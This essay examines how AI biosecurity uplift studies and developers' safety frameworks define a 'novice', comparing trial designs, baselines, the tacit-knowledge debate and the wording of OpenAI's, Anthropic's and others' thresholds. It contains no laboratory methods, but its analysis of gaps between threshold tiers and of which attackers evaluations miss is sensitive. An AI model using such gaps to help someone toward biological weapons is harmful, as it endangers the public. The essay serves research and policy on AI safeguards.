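# Who counts as a novice in studies of AI help with biology and in AI safety frameworks

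## What uplift studies measure and what "novice" can mean

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much better people do a task with help from an AI model. Researchers have run such studies on programmers, law students and customer service staff, but much of the interest comes from biosecurity, the field that tries to prevent accidental or deliberate mass harm from biology. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can provide a lot of information about laboratory work. AI developers, governments and outside researchers want to find out whether such a model could help a "novice", someone without the relevant expertise, make some progress toward a biological weapon. The word appears in developers' safety policies and in the titles of scientific papers, but its meaning varies from one document to the next.

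### Uplift, control groups and baselines

Uplift is how much better people do with an AI model than without it, given the same other resources. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compares people who have AI with people who have only the internet. This is the usual comparison, and a sensible one, because the internet already holds textbooks, published methods and instructional videos. If someone succeeds with a chatbot but would also have succeeded with a search engine, the chatbot provided no uplift.

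*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of rules for such experiments, lists conflicting uses of the word "uplift". Researchers at the think tank RAND count any gain in human performance from AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) ties the term to bad actors and harmful tasks. Anthropic uses it for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without saying how to measure it, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which is not about people. The word also implies that AI helps. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 researchers experienced in running uplift studies, calls the name a misnomer because some experiments find that AI leaves people no better off.

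To measure what difference an AI model makes, researchers compare people who use it with a control group who work without it, usually with the ordinary internet. The control group shows what would have happened anyway. The largest public trial of this kind in a wet lab (a laboratory where people handle cells, liquids and other physical materials) took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research organisation, recruited 153 people and set them five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Of these, 77 had the internet and the leading models of three AI companies, while 76 had the internet alone (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The organisers blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and on the network, including the AI summaries above search results.

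Participants were assigned to groups at random. If they had chosen for themselves, the most technically confident might have picked the AI group, and their success would have looked like an effect of the model. In large groups, random assignment spreads such differences about evenly, including differences that nobody measured. The pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) had only five people in each group, so one unusually skilled participant could raise a group's success rate by twenty percentage points. Zhang and colleagues had ten of their participants alternate between working with and without AI from task to task, so that each person's results with AI could be compared with their own results without it.

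It is harder to keep a control group from using the treatment in an uplift study than in a drug trial, where patients usually can't buy the drug themselves. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, points out that participants in an uplift study can use a chatbot on their own time. Researchers also have to decide what "without AI" should include. Some of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed gave the control group a search engine, and others gave it access to human experts, which makes it much harder for the AI group to do better.

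The baseline success rate is the share of the control group that succeeds. In the Active Site trial, 5 of the 76 people in the control group completed the core sequence of three tasks, a baseline of 6.6%. The baseline limits how much uplift a study can find. If 80% of people succeed unaided, AI can add at most 20 percentage points. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can finish. But if the baseline is very low, each group may have only a handful of successes, and chance can outweigh the effect of the model. Hong and colleagues had planned the Active Site trial for a baseline of 18.8%, and the lower figure left it with much less power to detect a difference. The baseline also affects how large a result sounds. A rise from 1% to 2% can be described as a doubling or as one more success per hundred people.

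The choice of who counts as a "novice" affects measured uplift because the baseline depends on who takes part. The baseline should be higher for people with more training, which leaves less room for uplift, and may fall to zero for people with less. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in an essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that experts had disagreed sharply about what novices could do. He counts a measured baseline among the trial's main benefits.

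### Studies, benchmarks and thresholds

An uplift study is easy to confuse with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring AI models. A benchmark needs no human participants, and developers can rerun it on each new model, which they cannot do with a two-month laboratory trial. Some benchmarks include human scores for comparison, but these generally come from experts. According to the METR essay, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

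A benchmark score is evidence about what the model knows, but it doesn't measure whether a novice can get that knowledge out, recognise it as correct and act on it. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the benchmark questions in technical vocabulary, and that a novice may not know what to ask or when an answer is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap on written questions, where models working alone often did better than the people using them. Benchmarks can also understate what a person could do with AI help, because they usually give the model one attempt at each question, while a person can go back and forth with several models for hours.

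Studies also differ in what they ask participants to do. Some have them answer written questions or draft a plan, while others have them work in a wet lab. Romero-Severson and colleagues call gains on written tasks "knowledge-based uplift" and reserve "real uplift" for gains in practical skill, reasoning that, for an untrained person, being able to describe laboratory work is far from being able to do it.

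A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking the capabilities of its models to the safeguards it will apply. A threshold in that framework is the capability level that calls for stronger safeguards. Biology thresholds often name the kind of person the model would be helping, so a study result can't show by itself that a model has crossed one. Someone at the company has to judge whether the people in the study are similar enough to the people described in the policy, and that judgement can't be more reliable than the descriptions of both groups.

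### Why the actor's expertise matters

Novices are a concern mainly because there are so many of them. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, September 2026) reports that the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, polled over a hundred national security specialists, who saw AI's chief threat as a lower barrier to entry for less-skilled actors and states. If only a few thousand people can do something dangerous, and hardly any of them want to, it may never happen. A tool that enables millions more people to do it makes an attempt more likely, even if each newcomer is just as unlikely to try.

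Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives rough estimates for one scenario, in which one to five attackers make a virus and start an epidemic. He counts about 150,000 people with doctorates in wet-lab biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and 200 million others. He estimates that about 20% of the doctorate holders, 1% of the STEM graduates and 0.1% of the rest could do the laboratory work today. He raises these shares to 40%, 11% and 1% for a hypothetical AI model good enough to coach people through the laboratory work and the planning.

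Doctorate holders gain the most in percentage points, but their 20-point gain adds only 30,000 people. The STEM graduates' 10-point gain adds two million, and the tiny gain among everyone else adds 1.8 million. After allowing for people whom the authorities would catch or stop, and for the uncertainty in every input, Righetti's estimate of the number of capable people rises from about 89,000 to about 981,000.

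The risk grows somewhat more slowly than the number of people, because Righetti assumes that someone with a biology doctorate is currently ten times as likely as a STEM graduate to make an attempt in a given year. His estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises roughly sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1%. These figures are judgements with very wide ranges, and the six subject-matter experts and five forecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower medians (0.1% rising to 0.6%). But the structure of the argument holds even with considerable disagreement about the inputs, and it shows why "novice" needs a precise definition. "Helping novices" could describe two different problems: a model that helps 20 million people with science degrees, or one that also helps 200 million people without them.

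### Four groups with one name

The people whom developers and researchers have in mind when they write about novices fall into roughly four groups:

- laypersons, who have no scientific or technical training beyond school;
- people with a basic science or technical background, such as an engineering degree or a few university science courses;
- biology undergraduates, who are studying the right subject and may or may not have done any laboratory work;
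- scientists from another field, who hold a doctorate or have equivalent research experience outside the specialty that the task needs.

A single study can include several kinds of novice. Zhang and colleagues define novices as people with "little to no experience conducting complex biological experiments". Under that definition, they recruited ten people from subjects such as English, philosophy and political science, and 47 people with STEM backgrounds who could program. Four-fifths of the Active Site participants were undergraduates. Half of the participants came from biological fields, about a third from other sciences and engineering, and the rest from the humanities and elsewhere. The Los Alamos pilot recruited national laboratory employees who had no wet-lab experience, a description that would fit both a nuclear physicist and an accountant.

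Each definition picks out people who lack something, but what they lack differs, because "novice" covers at least six traits and a person can have some of them without the others. The researchers were not mistaken to define the word differently.

Formal education is the trait that policies and papers mention most readily, because it is easy to check. A second trait is how relevant that education is to the task. Master's degrees in history and microbiology are the same level of education, but only the microbiology degree teaches what a cell culture should look like.

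A third criterion is hands-on laboratory experience, which the Active Site trial relied on. Participants could have had no more than two weeks of practice with the relevant laboratory techniques, but the eligibility criteria set no limit on degrees. A biology student who has never worked in a laboratory would therefore qualify, as would a physicist with a doctorate and no time at a biology bench. The trial would exclude a technician who left school at eighteen and has spent five years growing cells for a company.

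The same three people can also be sorted by education. Righetti's list of possible attackers includes a category of "non-expert" individuals, who have at most an undergraduate degree, and one of highly skilled individuals, who have doctorates in a relevant domain. The technician and the student are both non-experts by this measure, although the technician is probably the most dangerous of the three at a laboratory bench. The physicist fits neither category, having more than an undergraduate degree but no doctorate in a relevant domain.

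General ability is harder to judge from an application form. In the control group of the Active Site trial, people who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at one of the tasks, while prior biology experience did not predict success. The finding about experience is limited because the trial had already excluded anyone with much laboratory experience, and a trait that barely varies cannot predict much. Still, these results are a reason to ask how a study recruited its volunteers. Students from universities around Boston and randomly chosen adults might have equally little laboratory practice but perform very differently.

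Novices in biology also differ in their skill with AI tools. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift in a person who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might do well after six months of learning it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers report both participants' expertise in the subject and their experience with AI. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training in using the models, but use in the AI group still ranged from almost none to very heavy. Some participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues were novices in biology but close to professionals with AI, having worked on evaluating language models or writing prompts for them. An uplift result always depends on both what the model can do and what its users can get out of it, as Righetti stresses in the METR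 essay. What users can get out of it will change as the public gets used to AI.

The last trait is access to equipment, money and help from other people. The Active Site participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory with an inventory of materials, which a lone amateur would have had to find, pay for and set up. But they worked alone, and the organisers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask a friend who knew biology. At Los Alamos, a specialist stepped in when a participant got stuck. Righetti's non-experts may number up to five and have between $10,000 and $1 million to spend. A study can recruit the right sort of person but give them resources that the attacker would not have, or deny them help that the attacker would seek.

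### Novice at what?

Whether someone is a novice depends on the task, and biosecurity researchers are concerned with many different tasks. A molecular biologist may be an expert at one stage of the work and a novice at the next. An essay from the University of Cambridge on AI-enabled biological threats makes a similar point about AI's usefulness, which it says depends on the stage of the work, who is doing it and what they can already do.

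The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the standard example. It was very wealthy, and its staff included doctors, engineers and microbiologists, but its attempt at a biological attack harmed no one. These specialists were far from laypersons by education, but Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on laboratory skill and AI risk, attributes the failure to their lack of experience with the particular steps involved.

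The Active Site trial shows the same thing among people recruited as novices. Nearly all of its control group failed to complete the core sequence, but the group succeeded more than half the time at one of the tasks within it. Its members qualified as novices when they arrived, but they may no longer have been novices at that task by the end of the summer, when they had spent up to 156 hours in a laboratory.

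### The dispute over tacit knowledge

How much it matters that someone is a novice depends on how hard the missing skills are to learn. This is the issue behind specialists' arguments about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing or watching and find hard to pass on in writing. Olvera gives the example of written instructions to handle a liquid gently. How gently depends on the material, the volume and the instrument, and a beginner who misjudges it can ruin a sample without ever learning why. If this sort of knowledge is the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, a text-based chatbot should be of limited use to a beginner.

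Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, think the term "tacit knowledge" has become falsely reassuring. Their October essay for SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, sorts laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Manual techniques take days with a supervisor and weeks without one. Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time takes weeks to months, as does learning to recognise common failures. Adapting a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest route to causing harm does not require it and that people who cite "tacit knowledge" fail to separate the skills that are quick to learn from the slow ones. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation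 AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier.

Jia and colleagues cite two figures as evidence that basic skills are within reach: the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022, and the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter an international engineering biology competition each year. These figures show that the skills are common. They are weaker evidence about a person working alone, because most of those students had teachers, and people are supposed to learn tacit knowledge by working beside someone who has it.

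Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, takes the opposite side in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She argues that analysts make the barrier look low by treating tacit knowledge as a set of tips that someone could write down. Some of this knowledge is personal and even unconscious, so skilled workers cannot explain what they are doing right. Some belongs to a team and is lost when the team breaks up, and some lies in how an organisation runs its work. Her main case is a Soviet weapon whose designers sent extensive written instructions and samples to a production plant in Kazakhstan. The plant took five years to achieve production, and its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them. She also argues that an AI user without knowledge of the field cannot tell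 good advice from bad.

The two sides are partly describing different jobs. Jia and colleagues consider one person learning enough to follow a laboratory procedure, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers an entire programme, from design through large-scale production to a working weapon. The staff of the Soviet plant were also not beginners. Her case is strong evidence that written instructions are not enough for industrial production, but much weaker evidence about making a small quantity in a small laboratory. The remaining disagreement is about which job an attacker would have to do, an empirical question that data on pipetting cannot settle.

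The Active Site trial provides some evidence for each side. The task at which more than half of the control group succeeded was one that the researchers had expected to be hard for beginners, because people usually learn it from a mentor. Yet hardly anyone finished the core sequence in eight weeks, which falls within the "weeks to months" that Jia and colleagues allow for carrying out a procedure. Poor manual skill does not explain all of the failures in the AI group. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and Sanders, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, an obstacle that shrinks as models improve.

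The dispute affects the four groups of novices differently. If a few weeks of practice are enough, a layperson can catch up with a biology student at the bench in that time. If the work takes years of judgement in the specialty, none of the four groups has it, although scientists from other fields have at least spent years finding out why experiments fail. If the difficulty is in noticing that the AI is wrong, a biology student with no lab experience may be better placed than a technician who does lab work every day.

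## Whom the developers' thresholds describe

Most developers use only a few words to describe the person in their biology thresholds, and the descriptions differ between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have also rewritten their descriptions since 2023, which changed who fits them.

### OpenAI's "novice"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives "novice" actors enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". The help must let these people do more than they could have done with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT.

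This version dates from April 2025. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a replacement was coming, prompted by cybersecurity rather than biology. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the announcement of the 2025 version, and its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) still used that version's "Biological and Chemical" category at the end of October.

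OpenAI's definition of a novice as "anyone with" a basic relevant technical background sets a minimum level of training but no maximum. Read literally, it includes virologists, who would not normally be called novices. OpenAI presumably has in mind someone near the minimum, but the definition leaves open how much training is too much.

It is also unclear what the background must be relevant to. Since the threshold concerns biological and chemical threats, the natural reading is that relevant training would help someone create them. A biology student and a hospital laboratory technician both have such training. Few people would call a civil engineer's technical background relevant. A programmer's might be, depending on how much of the work of creating a threat is done on a computer.

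The definition excludes laypersons. This matters more for weaker models than for very capable ones, because a model that is no use to laypersons could still be over the threshold, whereas a model that could guide a layperson through the whole process could almost certainly do the same for someone who had studied some biology.

OpenAI has also described these people in other ways. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, repeats the definition of a novice. But one of its examples is information that would be hard for a "non-specialist" to find, and a chemist with a doctorate is a non-specialist in virology. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* mentions "people with minimal expertise", which sounds like people with less training than the framework requires.

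### What OpenAI changed in 2025

OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 set its weapons thresholds partly by whom a model could help to create a known threat (OpenAI, 2023). At the Medium level, the model could help existing experts in advanced fields. At High, it could help "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" (the example was an introductory undergraduate biology course), and at Critical, "anyone". The thresholds did not use the word "novice".

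One introductory course is a very low threshold, which a history student could meet with a single elective. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* used the same threshold, requiring student participants to have taken at least one university-level biology course. The 2025 definition gives no example, and a "technical background" sounds like more than one course. The history student may therefore no longer qualify, although OpenAI could still interpret the phrase broadly enough to include them.

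The change for laypersons was larger. Under the 2023 draft, a model was Critical if it enabled anyone to create a known threat, and OpenAI would stop developing any model whose risk remained Critical after safeguards. The 2025 Critical threshold omits the clause about enabling anyone. A model that could help laypersons would now presumably count as High, because it could also help people with a basic background. OpenAI could continue developing it, but would need tighter security during development and safeguards before release.

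In 2025 OpenAI dropped the Medium level from its framework, saying it had played no operational part in the company's work. That level had described experts working on known threats, who no longer appear in the framework, and OpenAI had allowed itself to release models rated Medium. The draft framework had also rated a model High if it enabled an expert to develop any new threat, on the grounds that even a weak one was an early sign of worse to come. Since 2025 a new threat counts only if it is "highly dangerous", and a model that enables an expert to develop one is rated Critical.

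### Anthropic's "basic technical backgrounds"

The lower weapons threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, concerns "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)". A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help them create or obtain, and deploy, a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

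Anthropic does not require the background to be relevant to biology. STEM includes mathematics, computer science and civil engineering, so a programmer who last studied biology at school belongs to Anthropic's group but perhaps not to OpenAI's. Righetti's count of 20 million STEM graduates fits Anthropic's wording fairly well. OpenAI's wording covers only some of those graduates, but it also covers people who have relevant training but no degree.

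The degree is only an example ("e.g.") of a basic technical background, so two years of an engineering course or a technician's diploma could also qualify. The degree isn't a strict maximum either, but "basic" suggests that people with much more training are outside the group. The difficult case is a physicist with a doctorate, who has an advanced technical background in general but possibly none in biology. Whether the physicist counts depends on whether "basic" refers to technical training in general or to training in biology. A layperson has neither kind of training and so does not qualify.

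The two companies' thresholds also involve different tasks. OpenAI's novices have to create a threat, while Anthropic's have to make or obtain a weapon and also deploy it. Someone could be a novice at one of these tasks and fairly competent at the other.

The safeguards should stop a wider group of people than Anthropic's threshold describes. Once a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that their models will not noticeably raise the odds of a catastrophe caused by "individual users and relatively small teams". That group includes a virologist working alone, whose abilities the threshold does not take into account.

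### How Anthropic's group changed

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, mentioned no level of education. Anthropic (2023) set the threshold at any substantial increase in the risk of deliberate catastrophe, and expected the increase to come first from "non-state attackers". The term included terrorist groups and hackers but excluded about ten groups with the resources or backing of a state. It would have covered both a group of trained microbiologists and one person with only a school education. Anthropic also suggested experiments on people "with similar levels of expertise to real threat actors", but did not estimate that level.

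Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) introduced the basic technical background and the STEM degree as criteria. The threshold now depended on education rather than the absence of state backing, so it no longer covered microbiologists, who had too much training, or school-leavers, who had too little. Anthropic justified stronger safeguards at this threshold by the number of people who might become able to do this sort of damage. That is a good reason to concentrate on STEM graduates, but a weaker one for leaving out the far larger number of people with less education.

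An appendix to version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gives the fullest description of the attackers. They have "basic STEM backgrounds", some funding and up to a year to work, but "no initial specialized expertise". Anthropic compares what they could do with a model to what they could do with the online resources available in 2023.

"No initial specialized expertise" sets an upper limit on what the novice knows. It excludes a working virologist and possibly a recent microbiology graduate, but would include the physicist if "expertise" means expertise in the weapon. The limit applies only at the start, so if Jia and colleagues are right about learning times, Anthropic's novice could be reasonably good at lab work well before the year was over.

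In the document's main text, the model had to help people "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, while in the appendix it had to help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one. Help with a single stage would therefore be enough only under the appendix.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) kept the phrase about basic technical backgrounds but dropped the appendix, which had specified a year, funding and no specialised expertise. It also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the threshold, which now covers only chemical and biological weapons that could be catastrophic. The phrase describing the people has stayed the same since 2024, but a STEM graduate with a year and a budget is very different from one with neither, and the current policy doesn't specify which of them the threshold describes.

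### Five other developers

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) sets its threshold at expert-level, interactive instruction that would enable a "non-subject matter expert" to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. Taken literally, the phrase includes everyone from laypeople to physicists and excludes only specialists in the weapon's field. This wording shows more clearly than any other developer's that a scientist from another field counts. It is less clear how broad the "subject" is, and so whether an immunologist is an expert in a task that calls for a virologist. When writing the rules for a study, Amazon read the phrase more narrowly, as someone with some technical education.

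Google DeepMind has moved from describing people's skill to describing their resources. The first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, in May 2024, had one threshold for helping a "non-expert" develop known biological threats and another for helping an expert, defined as someone with at least a doctorate, develop new ones. The February 2025 version replaced "non-expert" with "low-resourced actor", and the September 2025 version changed this to "low to medium resourced actors".

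"Resourced" normally refers to money, equipment and staff. On that reading, the change replaced one group with another that only partly overlaps it. A virologist working alone with little money or equipment is poorly resourced, but would have been an expert in 2024. A rich group of amateurs would have been non-experts in 2024 and might now have too much money to qualify. Google DeepMind may intend expertise to count as a resource, which would bring the two versions closer, but the phrase alone doesn't make that clear. The addition of "medium" in September 2025 widened the group under either reading.

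Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) refers directly to skill. One outcome it lists is the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to "low and moderate skill actors", and others concern high-skilled actors with high-impact weapons. Laypersons have low skill, so Meta's wording includes them, unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A scientist from another field would probably count as moderately skilled. The three grades cover everyone, but the boundaries between them are a matter of opinion.

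Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) defines the capability it tracks as significant uplift to "an actor" who wants to develop or deploy such a weapon, which could mean anybody. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) relies heavily on the model's behaviour. The model should answer fewer than one in twenty of the queries that xAI restricts. This rule applies whoever is asking, so it avoids having to define a novice, but it doesn't measure how much a model would help one if the restrictions failed.

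### The next tier up

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it enables an "expert" to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI doesn't define "expert", so the word might mean anyone with a doctorate in biology or only a leading figure in the field. A model also meets the threshold if it can complete the whole job using tools and equipment but no human intervention.

In March 2025, Anthropic added a second weapons tier for state programmes of moderate means. The 2025 appendix described this as raising a team with the skills of "entry-level PhD biologists" to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons team. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the mention of a state from the description and gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as its example. This extended the tier to private groups, but only for weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

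Three months later Anthropic rewrote the tier again "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its update notes (Anthropic, 2026). The model must now be able to replace scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a new weapon for which the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from top international programmes, and there might be hundreds of the specialists. The team's need for a specialist is judged against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and the weapon need only be capable of damage comparable to that of COVID-19. The revision thus lowered the level of harm required, but the model must now replace an expert, where before it only had to be of significant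 help.

### Who falls between the tiers

OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower tiers cover less skilled people and known weapons, while their upper tiers cover more skilled people and new weapons. A skilled person who wants a known weapon may therefore fit neither tier. The table shows how the tiers' wording applies to people who want a known weapon.

| Person seeking a known weapon | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
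|---|---|---|
| Layperson | Not a "novice" | Not in the lower tier |
| STEM graduate from an unrelated subject | Unclear, because the background may not be "relevant" | In the lower tier |
| Biology undergraduate | In the lower tier | Probably in the lower tier, even without the degree |
| Scientist from another field, working alone | In the lower tier only if "novice" has no ceiling | In the lower tier only if "basic" refers to biology |
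| Biologist with a doctorate, working alone | Hard to call a "novice"; the upper tier requires a new threat | Too much training for the lower tier; no team, and no new weapon, for the upper |
| Funded team with recent doctorates in biology | Hard to call "novices"; the upper tier requires a new threat | Too much training for the lower tier; the upper requires a new weapon |

Aum Shinrikyo falls into the gap because it had trained specialists and was not trying to invent anything new. Its members had more than basic technical backgrounds, and they were not novices under OpenAI's definition unless that definition sets no upper limit on expertise. Anthropic's 2023 wording and the Medium level of OpenAI's 2023 draft would both have covered them.

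A model could give skilled people real help before it reaches either company's threshold. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that outsiders can't tell good advice from bad, a model that is right most of the time would be useful to a biologist well before it was useful to a programmer. A developer could reply that the gap is harmless, since a model good enough to coach a STEM graduate through the work would also help a trained scientist, and the lower threshold would trigger safeguards against both. This is right if novices benefit from a model no later than scientists do, but the order could easily be the reverse.

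How bad that would be depends on how many such people there are and what they want. Righetti estimates that AI adds only 30,000 capable biologists, but that they pose as much risk as 300,000 STEM graduates would, because he thinks a biologist is more likely to make an attempt. That is still much less than the risk from the two million graduates whom AI adds. This supports building the main threshold around graduates, but it doesn't justify leaving out a threshold for people outside that group.

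In 2023 OpenAI said it was less worried about experts because they already have the expertise and because they have reputations. The first reason does not apply to a scientist from another field, who lacks the specialist knowledge that a model would supply. Because this scientist has long training in research, they may be among the people a good model helps most.

### Official texts

Governments have been even less specific. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 counted a model as dangerous if, among other criteria, it could lower the barrier for "non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The term required no technical background, so it covered laypeople and, arguably, scientists from unrelated fields. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

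California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, specifies the level of help a model gives but not who receives it. One catastrophic risk it covers is that a model provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon and so contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. The law applies equally whether the assistance goes to a school-leaver or a professor. In practice, it is most relevant to people with less training, because an expert gains little from expert-level help.

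The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses the term "malicious actors", which describes motive. The risk in the code is that a model significantly lowers the barriers to entry for these actors or significantly increases the impact they can achieve. Lowering barriers suggests novices, while increasing impact would include experts. OpenAI uses nearly the same words for the general risk in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, then adds its own tiers, with the novice in the second. None of these official texts contains OpenAI's definition of a novice. A company can comply with both sets of rules and still decide whose uplift to measure. Anthropic addresses the statutory definitions in separate compliance documents rather than in its policy.

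### Loose wording and its costs

The developers have reasons for wording their thresholds loosely. They are describing a danger that nobody has observed, and OpenAI admitted in 2023 that its levels were speculative. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its 2025 policy, "We are uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". It relied instead on a private list of worrying capabilities, which it planned to share with organisations such as government AI safety institutes. A company's internal working definition can therefore be much more exact than its public wording. Publishing the exact version might also tell an attacker which capabilities matter.

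Loose wording also lets a developer be cautious. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and it has sometimes treated a model as having reached one because it could not rule that out. A fixed rule could prevent such caution. If the policy counted only people with a bachelor's degree in science, a company could report in good faith that no such person had succeeded and ignore a college dropout who had.

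Thresholds can be hard to define precisely, as Anthropic found with a different one. In February 2026 it defined dramatic progress in automated AI research as compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified the wording in April. In July it revised the threshold again, saying it had "proven difficult to operationalize". Still, readers could find the ambiguity only because Anthropic had made a definite statement.

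Critics have focused on this sort of accountability. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a largely favourable commentary on the 2023 draft, called it "very vague" in several places and noted that it depended on the company honouring its spirit. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the 2025 version, says it is "not clear" what capability the High biology threshold is about. If "novice" can mean a biology student or a chemist with a doctorate, a company can decide which it meant after seeing who succeeded, and an honest company might do this without noticing. Anthropic concedes a version of this problem in its own policy, which says that flexibility "creates a challenge" because one actor's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

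The two sides are mostly arguing about different parts of the threshold. The case for judgement is strong for deciding how much help is too much and how to weigh a benchmark against a laboratory trial, but much weaker for defining the people involved. Stating whether a physicist with a doctorate counts, or how long the attackers have, would not give attackers useful information, and a developer could still revise the definition in the next version. Anthropic already provides this kind of detail for its upper tier, with separate footnotes on the team's budget and qualifications, the number of specialists, the size of the catastrophe and the year of comparison. Its lower tier covers millions more people, but the description of them includes only one example, in brackets.

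## Who took part in studies of written and planning tasks

Uplift studies based on written, coding or planning tasks are cheaper and safer than laboratory trials, but developers have published few of them. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI developers and lists only one such study, by Anthropic, leaving out an older OpenAI trial of GPT-4. Under "Participants", the Anthropic entry gives only the names of the two companies that supplied them.

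### Three early studies

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first of these studies, a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students and instructors who were not scientists formed three groups of three or four, and anyone with graduate-level training in the sciences was excluded. The groups had an hour to question several chatbots about how someone might cause a pandemic. In that time, the chatbots named candidate pathogens and outlined ways of obtaining them.

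None of the nine to twelve participants had a relevant technical background in the life sciences, although the rule allowed an undergraduate degree in another science. They were at MIT and had already heard experts discuss biological risks, so they probably had a better idea than most laypeople of what to ask. The study had no control group, and Soice and colleagues acknowledge that it was a qualitative exercise, not a rigorous experiment. They still conclude that chatbots will make pandemic agents accessible to people with little or no laboratory training, but a one-hour chatbot exercise with no laboratory work cannot establish that.

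In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest used red-teaming, in which teams called cells played attackers and planned an attack. Some cells had a language model, and a control group had only the internet. OpenAI summarises the study as concluding that language models did not increase access to information at the time. It attributes the difference from its own results partly to RAND's use of teams, which also worked for much longer, but does not mention the team members' training. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) also leaves out their training when it cites what appears to be the same experiment, which found no statistically significant difference between the plans. Teams are harder to classify as novices than individuals are, because one member who has studied biology can make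 up for several who haven't.

OpenAI's January 2024 trial had 100 participants. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and professional wet-lab experience, and fifty were students, who needed to have taken at least one university-level biology course. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five research tasks, and participants answered them in writing in sessions of up to five hours. Half of each group, chosen at random, had GPT-4 as well as the internet.

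With GPT-4, the experts' average accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these differences was statistically significant.

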